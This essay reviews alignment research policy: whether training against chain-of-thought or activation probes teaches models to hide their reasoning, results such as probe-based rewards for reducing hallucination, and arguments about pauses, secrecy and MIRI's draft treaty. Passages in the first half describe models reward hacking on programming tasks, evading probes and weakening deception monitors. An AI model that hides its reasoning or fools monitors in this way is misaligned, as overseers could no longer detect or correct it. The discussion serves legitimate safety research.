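The same critic expected AI companies to adopt any useful method that nobody had yet shown to teach concealment, and thought companies should instead have to show that a method doesn't teach it before using it. The critic claimed that Anthropic had at first trained against the chain of thought, and that OpenAI had needed a whole paper to make the case against doing so, yet still used a related method without measuring whether it also taught concealment. The critic therefore expected companies to use any apparent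 cure for reward hacking immediately, even without a trustworthy held-out monitor.

Nanda answered that researchers can check activations in many ways. If simple probes fail, more complex ones or activation oracles may still work, and researchers who can no longer detect one concept might still detect others. He thought concealment would be easy to demonstrate, and said he would give the job to a junior researcher. He expected it to be harder to persuade companies to care, because the value of readable reasoning is obvious, whereas interpretability had so far proved important only in probes that detect misuse.

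### Byrnes's exception

*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* accepts the argument against simple versions of this training in language models. Byrnes would change his mind if interpretability became so thorough that no bad thought could escape detection, but he considers that unlikely. He makes an exception for a different kind of system, modelled on the brain.

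People feel distress when they learn that a distant friend is suffering. Byrnes infers from this that the brain's reward responds to what a person believes as well as what they see. One part of the brain is therefore reading the activity of another part and turning it into reward, as a developer does when training a model on a probe.

He thinks the reading keeps working because the brain stores beliefs and desires separately. Rewards change what people want, while beliefs change to predict the world better, so the reward does not directly reshape the beliefs that produced it. A language model has no such division, and training can change the activations that a probe reads.

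In a correction added on 13 February 2026, Byrnes considered a system that already has one deceptive plan that would set off the alarm and another that would not. The reward would not create the second plan, but would reinforce it if the system happened to try it. Byrnes still thought the design was worth studying and much less obviously doomed than the equivalent for language models. One reader suggested imitating the brain's division with gradient routing, a technique that confines some updates to chosen parts of a network. Nobody in the discussion knew whether a language model has separate parts for beliefs and desires, or how to create them without making the model less capable.

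### Uses that may leave monitors intact

Some methods use a model's activations in training without training the model to pass a monitor. Fine-tuning a model (training it further) on a narrow fault such as insecure code can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Nanda helped to develop, is meant to prevent this. Researchers identify directions in the activations that represent unwanted concepts and remove them during fine-tuning, so the model has to learn the task without them.

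According to Nanda, this can work because training takes the easiest route. The ablation only has to make another way of learning the task easier, but if the task can't be learned without the forbidden concept, the model will find a way around the ablation. Simply removing the pirate directions therefore fails in McGrath's example, where every sum comes in a pirate's voice, whereas a model can learn to write insecure code without treating its author as malicious. Nanda was cautious about CAFT, saying it "seems to somewhat work".

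Choosing what to remove matters as much as removing it. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a related method that tests each feature that might cause misalignment in two ways. The researchers strengthen the feature in the original model to see whether bad behaviour increases, then push against it in a misaligned model to see whether bad behaviour falls. This helps separate features that cause the behaviour from those that only accompany it.

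Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, went further and rewarded a model for scoring well on probes. This Goodfire study of hallucinations used Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small open model from Google. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, searched the web to label the claims in Gemma's answers as supported or hallucinated, and the team trained probes to predict the labels. When these probes flagged a claim, Gemma could keep, retract or correct it. Other probes scored the retractions and corrections, and their scores were the main part of the reward.

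The scoring probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processed text from the model in training, so the model in training could not raise its reward just by changing its own activations. The team also multiplied the probes' score by ratings for legibility and relevance, to discourage strange text that happened to score well on a probe.

The complete system hallucinated 58 per cent less than the original model, but most of the reduction came from correcting answers as the model wrote them. Placing corrections in an answer made the rest of it more accurate, which accounted for 35 percentage points, and the corrections themselves accounted for another 13. Without them, the trained model hallucinated 10 per cent less than the original. It had not become vaguer, since it made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before. Computing the rewards with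 probes cost about $3,800, while Prasad and colleagues estimated that using Gemini and web search would have cost about $344,000.

The scoring probes also worked as well on the trained model's activations as on the original's, which is the most important result for the argument about monitors. But Prasad and colleagues warned that more training might change this. Hallucinations are also an unusually favourable case, because the team could check the probes by looking up facts outside the model. A developer training a model not to deceive would often have no such evidence, and might not notice if the probes stopped working.

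*The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* (July 2026), a review by a researcher at Aether, an AI safety group, gives another reason for the success. A model can easily learn to state what it knows and admit what it does not, so honesty was an easy way to earn the reward. The review reports similar results elsewhere. In one set of experiments, models had to solve programming problems but could access the code that graded them. A penalty based on a probe eliminated reward hacking in every run, although the probe was only about 80 per cent accurate. However, a minority of runs showed signs that the model was evading the probe.

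The review also describes *The Obfuscation Atlas*, by Taufeeque and colleagues, which partly answers one of Nanda's questions. They proved that when a probe affects only the reward, standard reinforcement learning does not calculate how to change the activations to fool it. Training can still put indirect pressure on the activations by teaching the model to produce different text. They found that stronger penalties, combined with a requirement that the trained model stay close to the original, made honest behaviour more likely in all four models they tested.

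### What a ban on the research would leave unknown

The Aether researcher borrows a rule from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Under this rule, developers may train on any measure of alignment as long as they keep other measures independent enough to test the result. They could therefore use activations in training in some ways, but could not train on every reliable monitor.

To follow the rule, a developer has to know which monitors are independent. Two monitors may have the same blind spots, or training against one may weaken the other. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* argues that probes are easier to hold out than monitors of written reasoning. Researchers can train new probes on different data or in different parts of a network, but if some reasoning moves out of the text, no monitor that reads the text will find it. Aether is studying how far different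 probes fail together, which is still unknown. A ban on using these methods in frontier training would let that work continue on smaller models, but a ban on the research would stop it, and developers would have to guess which monitors they could still trust.

Leaving monitors out of training would also not be enough to keep them working. Taufeeque and colleagues found that general deception probes could become much less accurate during ordinary reinforcement learning, even when no probe was used to penalise the model. A new probe trained for the particular misbehaviour still detected it. Researchers who want to keep held-out monitors reliable therefore need to know when ordinary training makes them inaccurate and how to replace them. Some of the experiments needed to learn this are ones that opponents of training against monitors would rather nobody ran.

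The best reason for banning the research as well is that a good method may be hard to keep out of frontier training once someone has published it. In July 2026, only five months after the original hallucination paper, Goodfire announced a private test version of Silico, a platform for training language models, and used it to reproduce the work. A ban limited to frontier training would have to cover customers who buy the method as a service. It would also leave open whether a far more capable model would find ways around the same probes, because experiments on a model of Gemma's size cannot show this.

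## The case for leaving alignment research unrestricted

Many opponents of restrictions want safety researchers to work with the most capable models available, without limits on models or computing power, because experiments on small models cannot show how a far more capable one would behave. A separate argument against secrecy is that a small field needs open criticism to find its errors. Opponents also argue against both limits and secrecy on the grounds that safety researchers add too little to capabilities for their restraint to matter, and that only cautious people will hold back.

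### Learning by trial

Nora Belrose (2023) argued in *AI pause will likely backfire* that it is nearly impossible to get a complex system right on the first try, so engineers have to see what it does, correct it and try again. A pause would interrupt this cycle by confining alignment researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought they could already align fairly well.

Belrose described the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020 as an earlier "pause". With nothing like a general intelligence to study, researchers wrote theory, argued about philosophy and ran toy experiments. She thought little of the results. MIRI had admitted that its efforts failed, and Stuart Russell's work on "assistance games", in which a machine learns what a person wants by helping them, had turned out to be mostly irrelevant to modern deep learning. She expected that in another pause, plausible but false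 ideas would become orthodoxy because no experiment could refute them.

The comparison is imperfect, because researchers in a new pause would still have every model that existed when it began. The failure of older theories also does not show that today's experiments will succeed. But later events support part of her argument. If developers had stopped at GPT-4, OpenAI could not have run its 2025 experiments on penalising "bad thoughts" in reasoning models, because those models came later, though nobody would have needed the results yet.

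Belrose did not defend every kind of alignment research. She warned that too much training against jailbreaks might teach a model to see its users as enemies, and cited a conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot called a user a potential threat. One conversation cannot show that such training caused the chatbot's reply, but researchers could test the idea if they were free to do so.

She also predicted that governments enforcing a pause would make safety researchers seek approval for their work, in case it advanced capabilities. If an experiment takes a month and its approval takes another, a team that waits for each result before planning the next experiment completes six a year instead of twelve.

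Some researchers still defend the argument from trial and error. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who thinks alignment is easier than expected because "we can fail at it many times and still be OK". He reasons that AI has improved smoothly, so no new model will suddenly be powerful enough to make a mistake irreversible. Belrose also relied on progress being smooth. She attributed almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment to sudden jumps in capability, and thought a pause would make a jump more likely. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, it grows sixteenfold in ten years. Developers could use all of that growth at once if a government suddenly lifted a ten-year pause.

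Capable models may also be needed to do the research. *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that building superintelligence safely could take a huge amount of work in a short time, while human researchers are slow and scarce. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI agents had found better ways to reduce deception in a model than experienced researchers had proposed. The agents' best method also worked on a model 4.5 times larger. These results are a reason to give safety researchers capable assistants, but they also suggest that researchers can learn some things about larger models by experimenting on smaller ones.

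### More time with each generation

In their 2025 paper on misuse, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung left open how fast AI should advance. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argued that it should advance more slowly. They acknowledged that capable models help alignment researchers as objects of study and as assistants, but pointed out that researchers also need time to work with them.

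Suppose a race makes AI development twice as fast. Researchers then have half as long to study each generation of models, or use it in their work, before the next one replaces it. If 100 researchers normally have a year with each generation, the race reduces their effort from 100 researcher-years per generation to 50. If the fifth generation is the first dangerous one, they will have done 200 researcher-years of work before it arrives, rather than 400.

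This answers the claim that slowing capabilities gains nothing because it slows alignment equally. It is a weaker answer to Belrose, who opposed halting at one level of capability. A halt gives researchers more time with only one generation of models, rather than with every generation as a slowdown does.

The timing of extra research matters if research becomes more productive as models improve, but not if its productivity stays constant. Suppose a month of work produces one unit of safety progress with today's models, then two, four and eight units with the next three generations. An extra 24 months would produce 24 units if researchers spent them all on today's models, 90 if they divided them equally among the four generations, and 192 if they spent them all on the last.

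In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) expects a "safety windfall" once researchers can study a system capable of AGI. He assumes that safety research would advance very rapidly for weeks or months, then fast for about a year before returns diminish. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment. He also favours speed because he considers only people alive today, some of whom would die waiting for the medical benefits of AI. Olle Häggström criticises that focus in *Full speed ahead*. If future generations counted too, the windfall could still exist, but there would be less reason to hurry towards it.

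A late pause requires that developers can still stop. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a race weakens this ability, and that safety research loses much of its value as a result. A test that shows a model is unsafe achieves little if competitive pressure keeps its developer from delaying the release.

*An AI slowdown is better than a pause*, a 2026 post, proposes slowing AI development so that as much progress as was made in 2025 would take five to ten years, partly because alignment may require more advanced AI. One reader replied that theoretical alignment had received almost no effort, and that governments could lift a pause if researchers turned out to need stronger models. Lifting a pause would work only if governments recognised the need and did it gradually, which Belrose doubted they would.

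Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that extra time helps only if safety research turns it into protection, and that nobody has measured how well it does so. In one scenario, the developer must finish the system within 30 months, and safety research must make it about 57 times less dangerous. This would take at least 17.2 months with all computing power devoted to safety. If safety research were half as productive, it would take at least 34.4 months, and even delaying development by a year would not be enough.

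In Gan's model, the growth in computing power that worried Belrose could also help safety. If computing power quadruples during a year's delay, a developer can follow its original path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use more of the rest for safety. A rule would have to hold the developer to its original pace. But the scenario assumes that safety research is equally productive with weak and strong models, which Belrose disputes.

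### Finding errors in public

Secrecy reduces the number of people who can spot researchers' mistakes, whereas limits on computing power still let researchers publish. Suppose a paper on a new monitor contains a serious error, and each reader has an independent 5 per cent chance of noticing it. The chance that every reader misses it is about 60 per cent with ten readers and less than 1 per cent with a hundred.

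Supporters of secrecy can reply that a trusted circle would choose better readers. If each member had a 30 per cent chance of noticing the error, ten of them would all miss it only about 3 per cent of the time. This reply is good when specialists know to look for the error, but less convincing when they share the mistaken assumption, because their chances of noticing it are then no longer independent. A circle can invite outsiders to review its work, but it may not know which outsider would see the problem.

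Belrose's history of the field is mixed evidence for openness. Bostrom's bestseller *Superintelligence* and Russell's ideas were public, so critics, including Russell's former student Rohin Shah, could examine them. But Belrose thought the field's main problem had been a lack of capable models to test its ideas on, which publication could not solve. MIRI's failure is also weak evidence against secrecy. The institute made most of its new research private in 2018, but Belrose blamed the failure on its approach, and much of the work she criticised was public.

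Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that secrecy also makes it harder for the public to debate AI and hold developers accountable. If research were shared only within a trusted circle, its members might correctly conclude that a monitor works, but regulators and voters would have to take their word for it. Independent auditors could help if they had both the paper and access to the model, since they would need to run the model to repeat the experiment.

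### How much safety research adds to capabilities

If capability researchers greatly outnumber safety researchers, restraint by safety researchers can slow capabilities only slightly. Gan's scenario gives a similar result for computing power. The developer uses half its computing power for capability research and 5 per cent for safety, and quadrupling the computing power for capability research doubles the speed of that research. Moving all the safety computing power to capability research would therefore speed it up by only about 5 per cent.

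This is an argument for exempting safety research from limits on computing power, although regulators would need to check that developers were not labelling capability research as safety work. It is less relevant to secrecy, because an idea can be valuable even if finding it took very little computing power.

Supporters of secrecy can also reply that the average contribution is misleading. Suppose safety researchers publish 1,000 papers, of which 999 each bring dangerous systems forward by an hour and one brings them forward by six months. Withholding that one paper would prevent about four-fifths of the total acceleration and leave the other 999 available to everyone.

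That paper is hard to recognise in advance. A reviewer with an 80 per cent chance of catching it, and a 5 per cent chance of wrongly flagging each harmless paper, would also withhold about 50 harmless papers. Even if the reviewer caught the dangerous one, secrecy would help only until someone else, such as a capability team, made the same discovery, perhaps three months later. Rare, important insights are therefore a reason to screen findings, but not to keep the whole field secret.

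Belrose's argument is hard to reconcile with the claim that safety researchers contribute little to capabilities. She gave RLHF as an example of progress in alignment, accepted that some such advances might also improve capabilities, and concluded that the two were "almost inseparable". If so, safety research may have added a good deal to capabilities. Someone who accepts both arguments has to believe that alignment depends on capability research much more than the reverse.

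### When only the cautious hold back

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. The change came in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages the risks of more capable models. One reason Anthropic gave was that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful companies "would set the pace" and responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research.

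*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, describes this as a collective action problem, because the total risk depends on what every leading developer does. It also reports a second reason for the change. Under the old policy, Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous level of capability, because doing so could force the company to adopt very costly safeguards or even pause. A restriction can therefore discourage developers from making the measurements it relies on.

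Restricting alignment research could also reduce safety researchers' influence. *Anthropic, and taking "technical philosophy" more seriously*, a critical post about the company's strategy, describes Anthropic as staying at the frontier to keep "a seat at the table" when governments decide AI policy. By the same reasoning, a safety researcher who refuses to work with the largest models will lose practice in using them, and companies may have less reason to listen to that researcher's advice. Belrose similarly expected the least safety-conscious researchers to join laboratories in countries without a pause.

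One weakness of this argument is that every company can consider itself the responsible one. If five companies do, each has a reason to continue, and together they create the race they say they fear.

How much a company loses by holding back also depends on its position. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leader with a follower six months behind. In the model, the leader can pause alone for about 12 months before the follower overtakes it. This illustrates why a leader may have time to spend on safety when a company level with its rivals does not. It is not independent evidence of how long a real leader could wait, because the model takes a 12-month catch-up time as an input.

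### Changing what others do

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a game between two countries to examine one-sided restraint. In the version that favours racing, each country gets 3 points if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Each country therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced than if both did.

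They think this exaggerates the benefits of racing, because a race increases the risk of catastrophe for everyone and the winner may not be able to dominate the loser. They therefore lower the payoffs to 1 for each country if both race and to 3 for a country that races alone. A country then no longer gains anything by racing if the other holds back, but it still gets 1 rather than nothing by racing if the other races. So racing is never the worse choice if the other country's decision is fixed.

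Their case for restraint depends on changing that decision. A country that races may convince its rival that it has to race too, and holding back makes this less likely. An enforceable agreement could also make racing less attractive. If it took 1 point from any country that raced, racing would earn 2 points against a country that held back and 0 against one that raced. Holding back would earn 3 and 0 in the same cases, so racing would never be the better choice. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum caution that only the order of the payoffs matters, and acknowledge that there are few concrete proposals for enforcing such an agreement.

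Norms can spread without enforcement. For example, Hubinger at Anthropic endorsed OpenAI's advice on chains of thought. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* explains that the company had also hoped other companies would adopt policies like its own, or that governments would base laws on them. But norms can weaken in the same way. Zvi Mowshowitz asked in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic could not.

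Law could bind companies that ignore a norm. In a passage that Glenn Lockwood quotes from *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called legislation "the only solution" to commercial pressure that makes it harder to focus on safety. But a national law would not bind foreign competitors. Belrose thought a global pause was very unlikely, and feared that the institutions needed to enforce one would increase the risk of permanent tyranny. Matthew Barnett, in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, warned that some past moratoriums had become indefinite bans, though governments and scientists had soon lifted others.

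If only some developers limit their computing power or keep their research secret, a law could require the rest to do the same, but this would work better for computing power than for secrecy. Inspectors can look for large data centres and monitor how developers use them, but they cannot easily tell whether a researcher has explained an idea to a friend at another company. A secrecy law would therefore depend heavily on researchers choosing to obey it.

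## The case for a treaty that bans capability research

The most detailed proposal for restricting AI research by law is a draft international agreement that MIRI's governance team published in November 2025. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes it as one example of how states could prohibit superintelligence. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition to limit the size of AI training runs, track the chips used for them, and ban research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable.

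*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes restrictions on research, though it calls such restrictions "controversial and normally a bad idea". Scher and colleagues propose them because they think developers are on course to build superintelligence before anyone knows how to align it. They think even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify stopping. They concede that governments do not yet have the political will to sign such an agreement, and they call their numerical limits guesses.

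### Why limits on computing are not enough

The draft measures training in floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. Nobody could use more than 10²⁴ of them to train a new model, or more than 10²³ to train an existing model further. Training that used more than 10²² would need approval. For comparison, the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train its V3 model.

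An earlier draft treaty, *an international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, which Andrea Miotti co-wrote, relied mainly on a limit of this kind. Scher and colleagues think such a limit alone would soon stop working, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. They cite *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024), which estimates that the number of operations needed for a given level of capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, after a little over four years a developer could match a 10²⁴ model with only 10²² operations, and would no longer need approval.

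The same trend would undermine the limit on chips. The draft lets people keep up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. As algorithms improved, that limit would have to fall to about five chips after one year and less than one after three to give the same protection. Governments would then have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider undesirable even if it is possible.

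Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer design cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, which equals almost two years of progress at the usual rate. Another invention like it, or a different approach to AI that needed far fewer chips, could make the limits obsolete with little warning.

The threefold figure comes from years in which researchers had more and more computing power for their experiments. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) leaves open how much algorithmic progress depends on such experiments, and whether blocking access to computing might even speed it up. If better algorithms depend on large experiments, a limit on computing would also slow algorithmic progress, so a separate ban on research would add less. However, MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*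 reports that recent progress appears to be much faster than threefold a year.

### What Article VIII restricts

Article VIII of the draft restricts research that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) or make the agreement harder to verify. It lists four kinds:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly increase its capabilities or dramatically reduce the computing it needs;
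- methods for training a model across scattered computers outside monitored facilities, or for evading the limits on training;
- advances in the manufacture of AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Research on a particular application, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal as long as it did not advance general capabilities. The article has no similar exemption for alignment research.

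An international organisation called the Coalition Technical Body would run the agreement from day to day. Its Research Controls division would classify restricted research as controlled or prohibited. Scientists could do controlled research, but their governments would have to monitor it and let the division review it. Nobody could do prohibited research, and member states could not fund, teach or publish it.

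The division could also move these boundaries, including at a researcher's request, but either the United States or China could veto a change. When waiting would pose a security risk, the head of the technical body could change the rules immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both countries approved it. The technical body could therefore ban a line of research at once, while a researcher who wanted a ban lifted would usually have to go through the slower procedure.

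The article covers only "significant" and "dramatic" improvements, but the ban proposed in the accompanying commentary covers all research that might make AI more capable or more efficient to train. Research on a method that teaches models to admit uncertainty and also makes them slightly better at answering questions would probably be legal under the article but not under the commentary. Research on RLHF would have raised the same problem.

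Scher and colleagues hope the ban will do negligible harm to research outside AI, but accept that it may have to be "somewhat broad within AI", a field that includes alignment research. After the draft appeared, a member of the team told a reader that they did not yet have good answers about the details of Article VIII.

Policing ideas is harder than policing data centres, but Scher and colleagues think it is possible because there are few experts. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers. American and Chinese officials could interview people who had worked on restricted topics, track their jobs, and place auditors in organisations whose projects were hard to distinguish from restricted research. Many alignment teams would fit that description. A researcher who accidentally discovered a more efficient training method would report it through a secure channel,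 much as governments already contain leaks of nuclear secrets.

### How the rules would apply to alignment experiments

The limits apply to training, so people could keep using any model that existed before the agreement, however large. MIRI estimates that 10²⁴ operations would cost around a million dollars. At that rate, 10²² would cost about $10,000 and 10²³ about $100,000. A team could spend up to about $10,000 on a training experiment without asking anyone. For a larger one, it would have to submit its code and data and get written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, either of whom could refuse.

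The six experiments below are invented, and the last column is a reading of the draft rather than a ruling by its authors.

| Experiment | Operations used in training | Probable treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Train a probe to detect deception in an existing model | Far below 10²² | No approval needed |
| Train an existing model to refuse known jailbreaks, using an established method | 10²¹ | No approval needed |
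| Do the same with a much larger collection of jailbreaks | 5 × 10²² | Both inspectors must approve |
| Train an existing model to debate, using a new method | 10²³ | Must wait until the technical body accepts the method |
| Test a new type of model that is easier to interpret and also much cheaper to train | 10²¹ | Small enough to need no approval, but probably restricted research |
| Train a deliberately misaligned model from scratch | 2 × 10²⁴ | Illegal without a special exemption |

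The treaty would hinder interpretability least, because much of it studies models that already exist. Researchers who needed more than 16 H100s would have to use a monitored facility, but they could do so remotely. Researchers would still need permission to study a company's private models, since the draft does not require developers to share them. Article VIII could also prohibit some interpretability work, as the fifth experiment shows. The article applies to research of any size, so even a small experiment could be illegal if it suggested a way to train models much more efficiently.

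The treaty would be more likely to restrict research on scalable oversight, as the debate experiment shows. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers while a person or a weaker model judges, in the hope that the truth is easier to defend. The experiment would use exactly the maximum compute that the draft allows for further training of an existing model, so its size would be allowed. However, above 10²² operations, inspectors could approve only techniques on a whitelist kept by the technical body.

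MIRI explains that monitored training could use algorithms that existed before the agreement, but monitors would flag any developed later because they would break the research rules. Scher and colleagues would treat a new method as evidence of restricted research, so a new alignment method could look like a violation to an inspector. The technical body could add the method to the whitelist, but the draft sets no deadline or criteria for that decision. While it waited, the team could try the method for less than $10,000, though opponents of restrictions doubt that small experiments show how a method will work on much more capable models.

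Guest and colleagues recommended building deliberately misaligned models for study, but the one in the table would need a different kind of permission. Article IV would let the technical body make exceptions for activities it considered safe, such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. These exceptions could allow supervised training above 10²⁴ operations, but Article III would give the United States and China a veto over each one. Neither article exempts alignment research in general, and "safety evaluation" usually means testing a model, so the term might not cover training one to misbehave.

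The researchers could instead take an existing model and make it misaligned with fewer than 10²³ operations. Even then, the technical body could pause any monitored training that showed "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", which the experiment would be designed to produce.

### When the restrictions would end

Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had a record of solving problems over several years and experts agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse and a cautious, globally monitored project to develop the technology. Alignment researchers would have to build their record under rules that delayed some of their experiments.

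Researchers would have plenty to work on. Developers cannot reliably prevent existing models from answering jailbreaks, exploiting flaws in their tasks or lying to users. Scher and colleagues cite these failures as evidence that the field is not ready for superintelligence, but they expect much harder problems to appear only in more capable systems. If so, success on today's models would not show that a method works on superintelligence, and the draft does not explain how experts could reach agreement without studying stronger models.

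Part of the proposed answer is to allow a lot of time. Scher and colleagues expect that the halt may have to last for decades, and Barnett and Scher say "years, decades, or centuries". Barnett and Scher would let people do more with AI as they came to understand it better. They also ask, but do not settle, under what conditions a highly secure international project could keep developing AGI during the halt. Such a project might provide the stronger models that alignment researchers need.

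Others hope to shorten the wait by having AI systems do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues call this "an irresponsible gamble" because the first AGIs might not be able to solve the problem quickly, and more capable ones would be more dangerous to build. Developers would also need the early systems to be aligned already, or to control misaligned ones well enough to get useful work from them, and Scher and colleagues think neither is likely.

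This is an argument against building stronger assistants, and the draft would still let researchers use existing ones. Anthropic's AI agents for research on deception, for example, would remain available if a halt began now. But an assistant that can speed up alignment research can probably speed up capability research too. Scher and colleagues warn that once a model can automate much of AI development, governments would have to control its use as well as the training of new models, which would require more intrusive monitoring.

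Whether slower alignment research would make people less safe depends on how much the halt slows capability research. Suppose that during a halt of T years, alignment research runs at a fraction f of its normal speed and illegal capability research runs at a fraction g of the normal speed for capability research. The halt delays safety methods by (1 − f)T years and dangerous systems by (1 − g)T years, so the margin between them changes by (f − g)T years. If alignment research runs at half speed and capability research at a tenth, a twenty-year halt adds eight years to the margin.

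An exemption for alignment research could improve on this or make it worse. Suppose people used the exemption to disguise capability research, which then rose to three-tenths of its normal speed. If alignment research rose to nine-tenths of its normal speed, the halt would add twelve years to the margin, but if it rose only to six-tenths, the halt would add six. These figures are invented, and they assume that a year of alignment research is equally valuable whichever models researchers have.

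Some critics who also want governments to control AI development reject that assumption. One agreed that a halt might need to last for decades, but thought banning AI research would be a mistake because it would damage alignment work. The critic argued that researchers need money, talent, computing power and more capable models as well as time, and would let them work with the strongest models that developers could safely control. The critic also said that in war games of long halts, the agreement had often broken down. If that happened, alignment progress made before the collapse would matter more than what researchers might have done decades later.

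Another reader thought the limit of 16 unmonitored chips was too strict and suggested 64, calculating that the largest known training run would take almost 2,000 years on 16. A member of the team replied that the relevant comparison was with the draft's own limit of 10²⁴ operations, which 16 chips could reach in about two years. A higher limit would help university groups run experiments on their own machines, but it would also help anyone trying to train a banned model in secret.

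A defender of the draft expected governments to make exceptions for alignment researchers. A team that needed more computing power could apply to the international body, which could ask independent experts to confirm the need and then provide a data centre. Article IV would allow something like this for experiments that the technical body considered safe. But the United States and China would both have to accept the exception, and either could refuse if it suspected that the other's alignment project was a cover for capability research.

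## How far alignment research has advanced capabilities

Under the draft treaty, inspectors would have reason to treat a new alignment method as possible capability research. Whether that suspicion is justified depends on how much alignment research has sped up capabilities, which differs between scalable oversight, interpretability and adversarial training.

The spillover from a safety finding is the head start it gives capability researchers, who might soon have found the same thing themselves. Showing that they used the finding is therefore not enough. Suppose a safety researcher publishes a method that makes capability research 5 per cent faster, and a capability team would otherwise have discovered it two years later. The method then brings capabilities forward by 5 per cent of 24 months, or about five weeks. If the team would have discovered it only three months later, the gain is less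 than a week. People who agree that a finding was very useful can still disagree about the spillover, because nobody can observe when someone else would have made the discovery.

### Learning from human feedback

RLHF is the best-documented case. It trains a model using rewards from a second model, which has learned to predict which answers people prefer. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Paul Christiano (2023) explained that he had developed the method at OpenAI from 2017 as a first step in alignment. He wanted to get it working so that researchers could move on to harder cases, where people would need AI's help to judge an answer. At the time, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought human judgements were too expensive to be a practical way to train AI.

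In 2022 OpenAI used RLHF to make InstructGPT, a family of models that followed instructions better than GPT-3 did. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. For a company selling answers to customers, RLHF was therefore more valuable than making the model over 100 times larger.

The comparison exaggerates the gain in capabilities, though. GPT-3 had learned to continue a text, so it might respond to a question by writing more questions. RLHF mostly taught the model to use abilities it already had, and the small model still knew much less than the large one. RLHF can also weaken some of a model's abilities, and researchers have tried to limit the loss by averaging the model's weights from before and after training.

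In what he called a wild guess, Christiano estimated that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a per cent between 2017 and 2020, and had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. He thought the effect was small because training a model to imitate good examples worked nearly as well, and because other people would have adopted RLHF once it became commercially important.

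A critic disputed both reasons in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. The critic thought that ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, had started a race between Google and Microsoft and had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. They attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF. When the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users within two months, the critic raised their estimate of its impact by half.

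Christiano accepted that ChatGPT could plausibly have attracted $10 billion in investment if total investment in AI was $200 billion to $500 billion, as the critic believed. He guessed that this increase of 2 to 5 per cent might bring AGI forward by one or two weeks. Allowing for other effects, he thought that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks. The critic thought the money ChatGPT attracted would speed up AGI three to five times as much as other AI investment, because more of it would go directly towards building AGI. Applying that multiplier to Christiano's guess of one or two weeks gives three to ten weeks.

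Those estimates are for ChatGPT as a whole, and RLHF was only part of it. Christiano gave more credit to the free and convenient chat window, and to the fact that few people had noticed how good language models had become. He compared two earlier OpenAI models and thought that text-davinci-003, which was trained with full RLHF, was only modestly better than text-davinci-002, which was trained to imitate answers that people rated highly. Other commenters noted that OpenAI might also have changed the training data, in which case the comparison is little evidence of RLHF's effect.

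The critic's best evidence was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, whose hostile replies made it hard to sell. An outside researcher had guessed that Microsoft trained it on example conversations, without OpenAI's RLHF process. If so, the next best method had produced a failed product. But this was a guess about one chatbot. Another commenter mentioned that the popular Character.AI service seemed to do well with fine-tuning and prompts.

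They also disagreed about who else would have developed RLHF. Christiano thought John Schulman's team at OpenAI, which he believed had built ChatGPT, would have used RLHF or something equally good without him. The critic answered that Schulman was himself motivated by safety and that no capability-focused company had built its own RLHF system by then. Anthropic had one, but many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

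Christiano added that some of the delay from avoiding RLHF would not have lasted, because people would have kept underestimating language models and then invested faster once they saw what the models could do. The lasting effect is therefore smaller than the initial one. Belrose has a similar worry about lifting a pause. Still, Christiano's estimate of a few days is one person's judgement of his own work. The evidence supports a spillover, probably of days or weeks, but does not rule out a larger one if ChatGPT made companies more willing to race.

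### From human judges to AI graders

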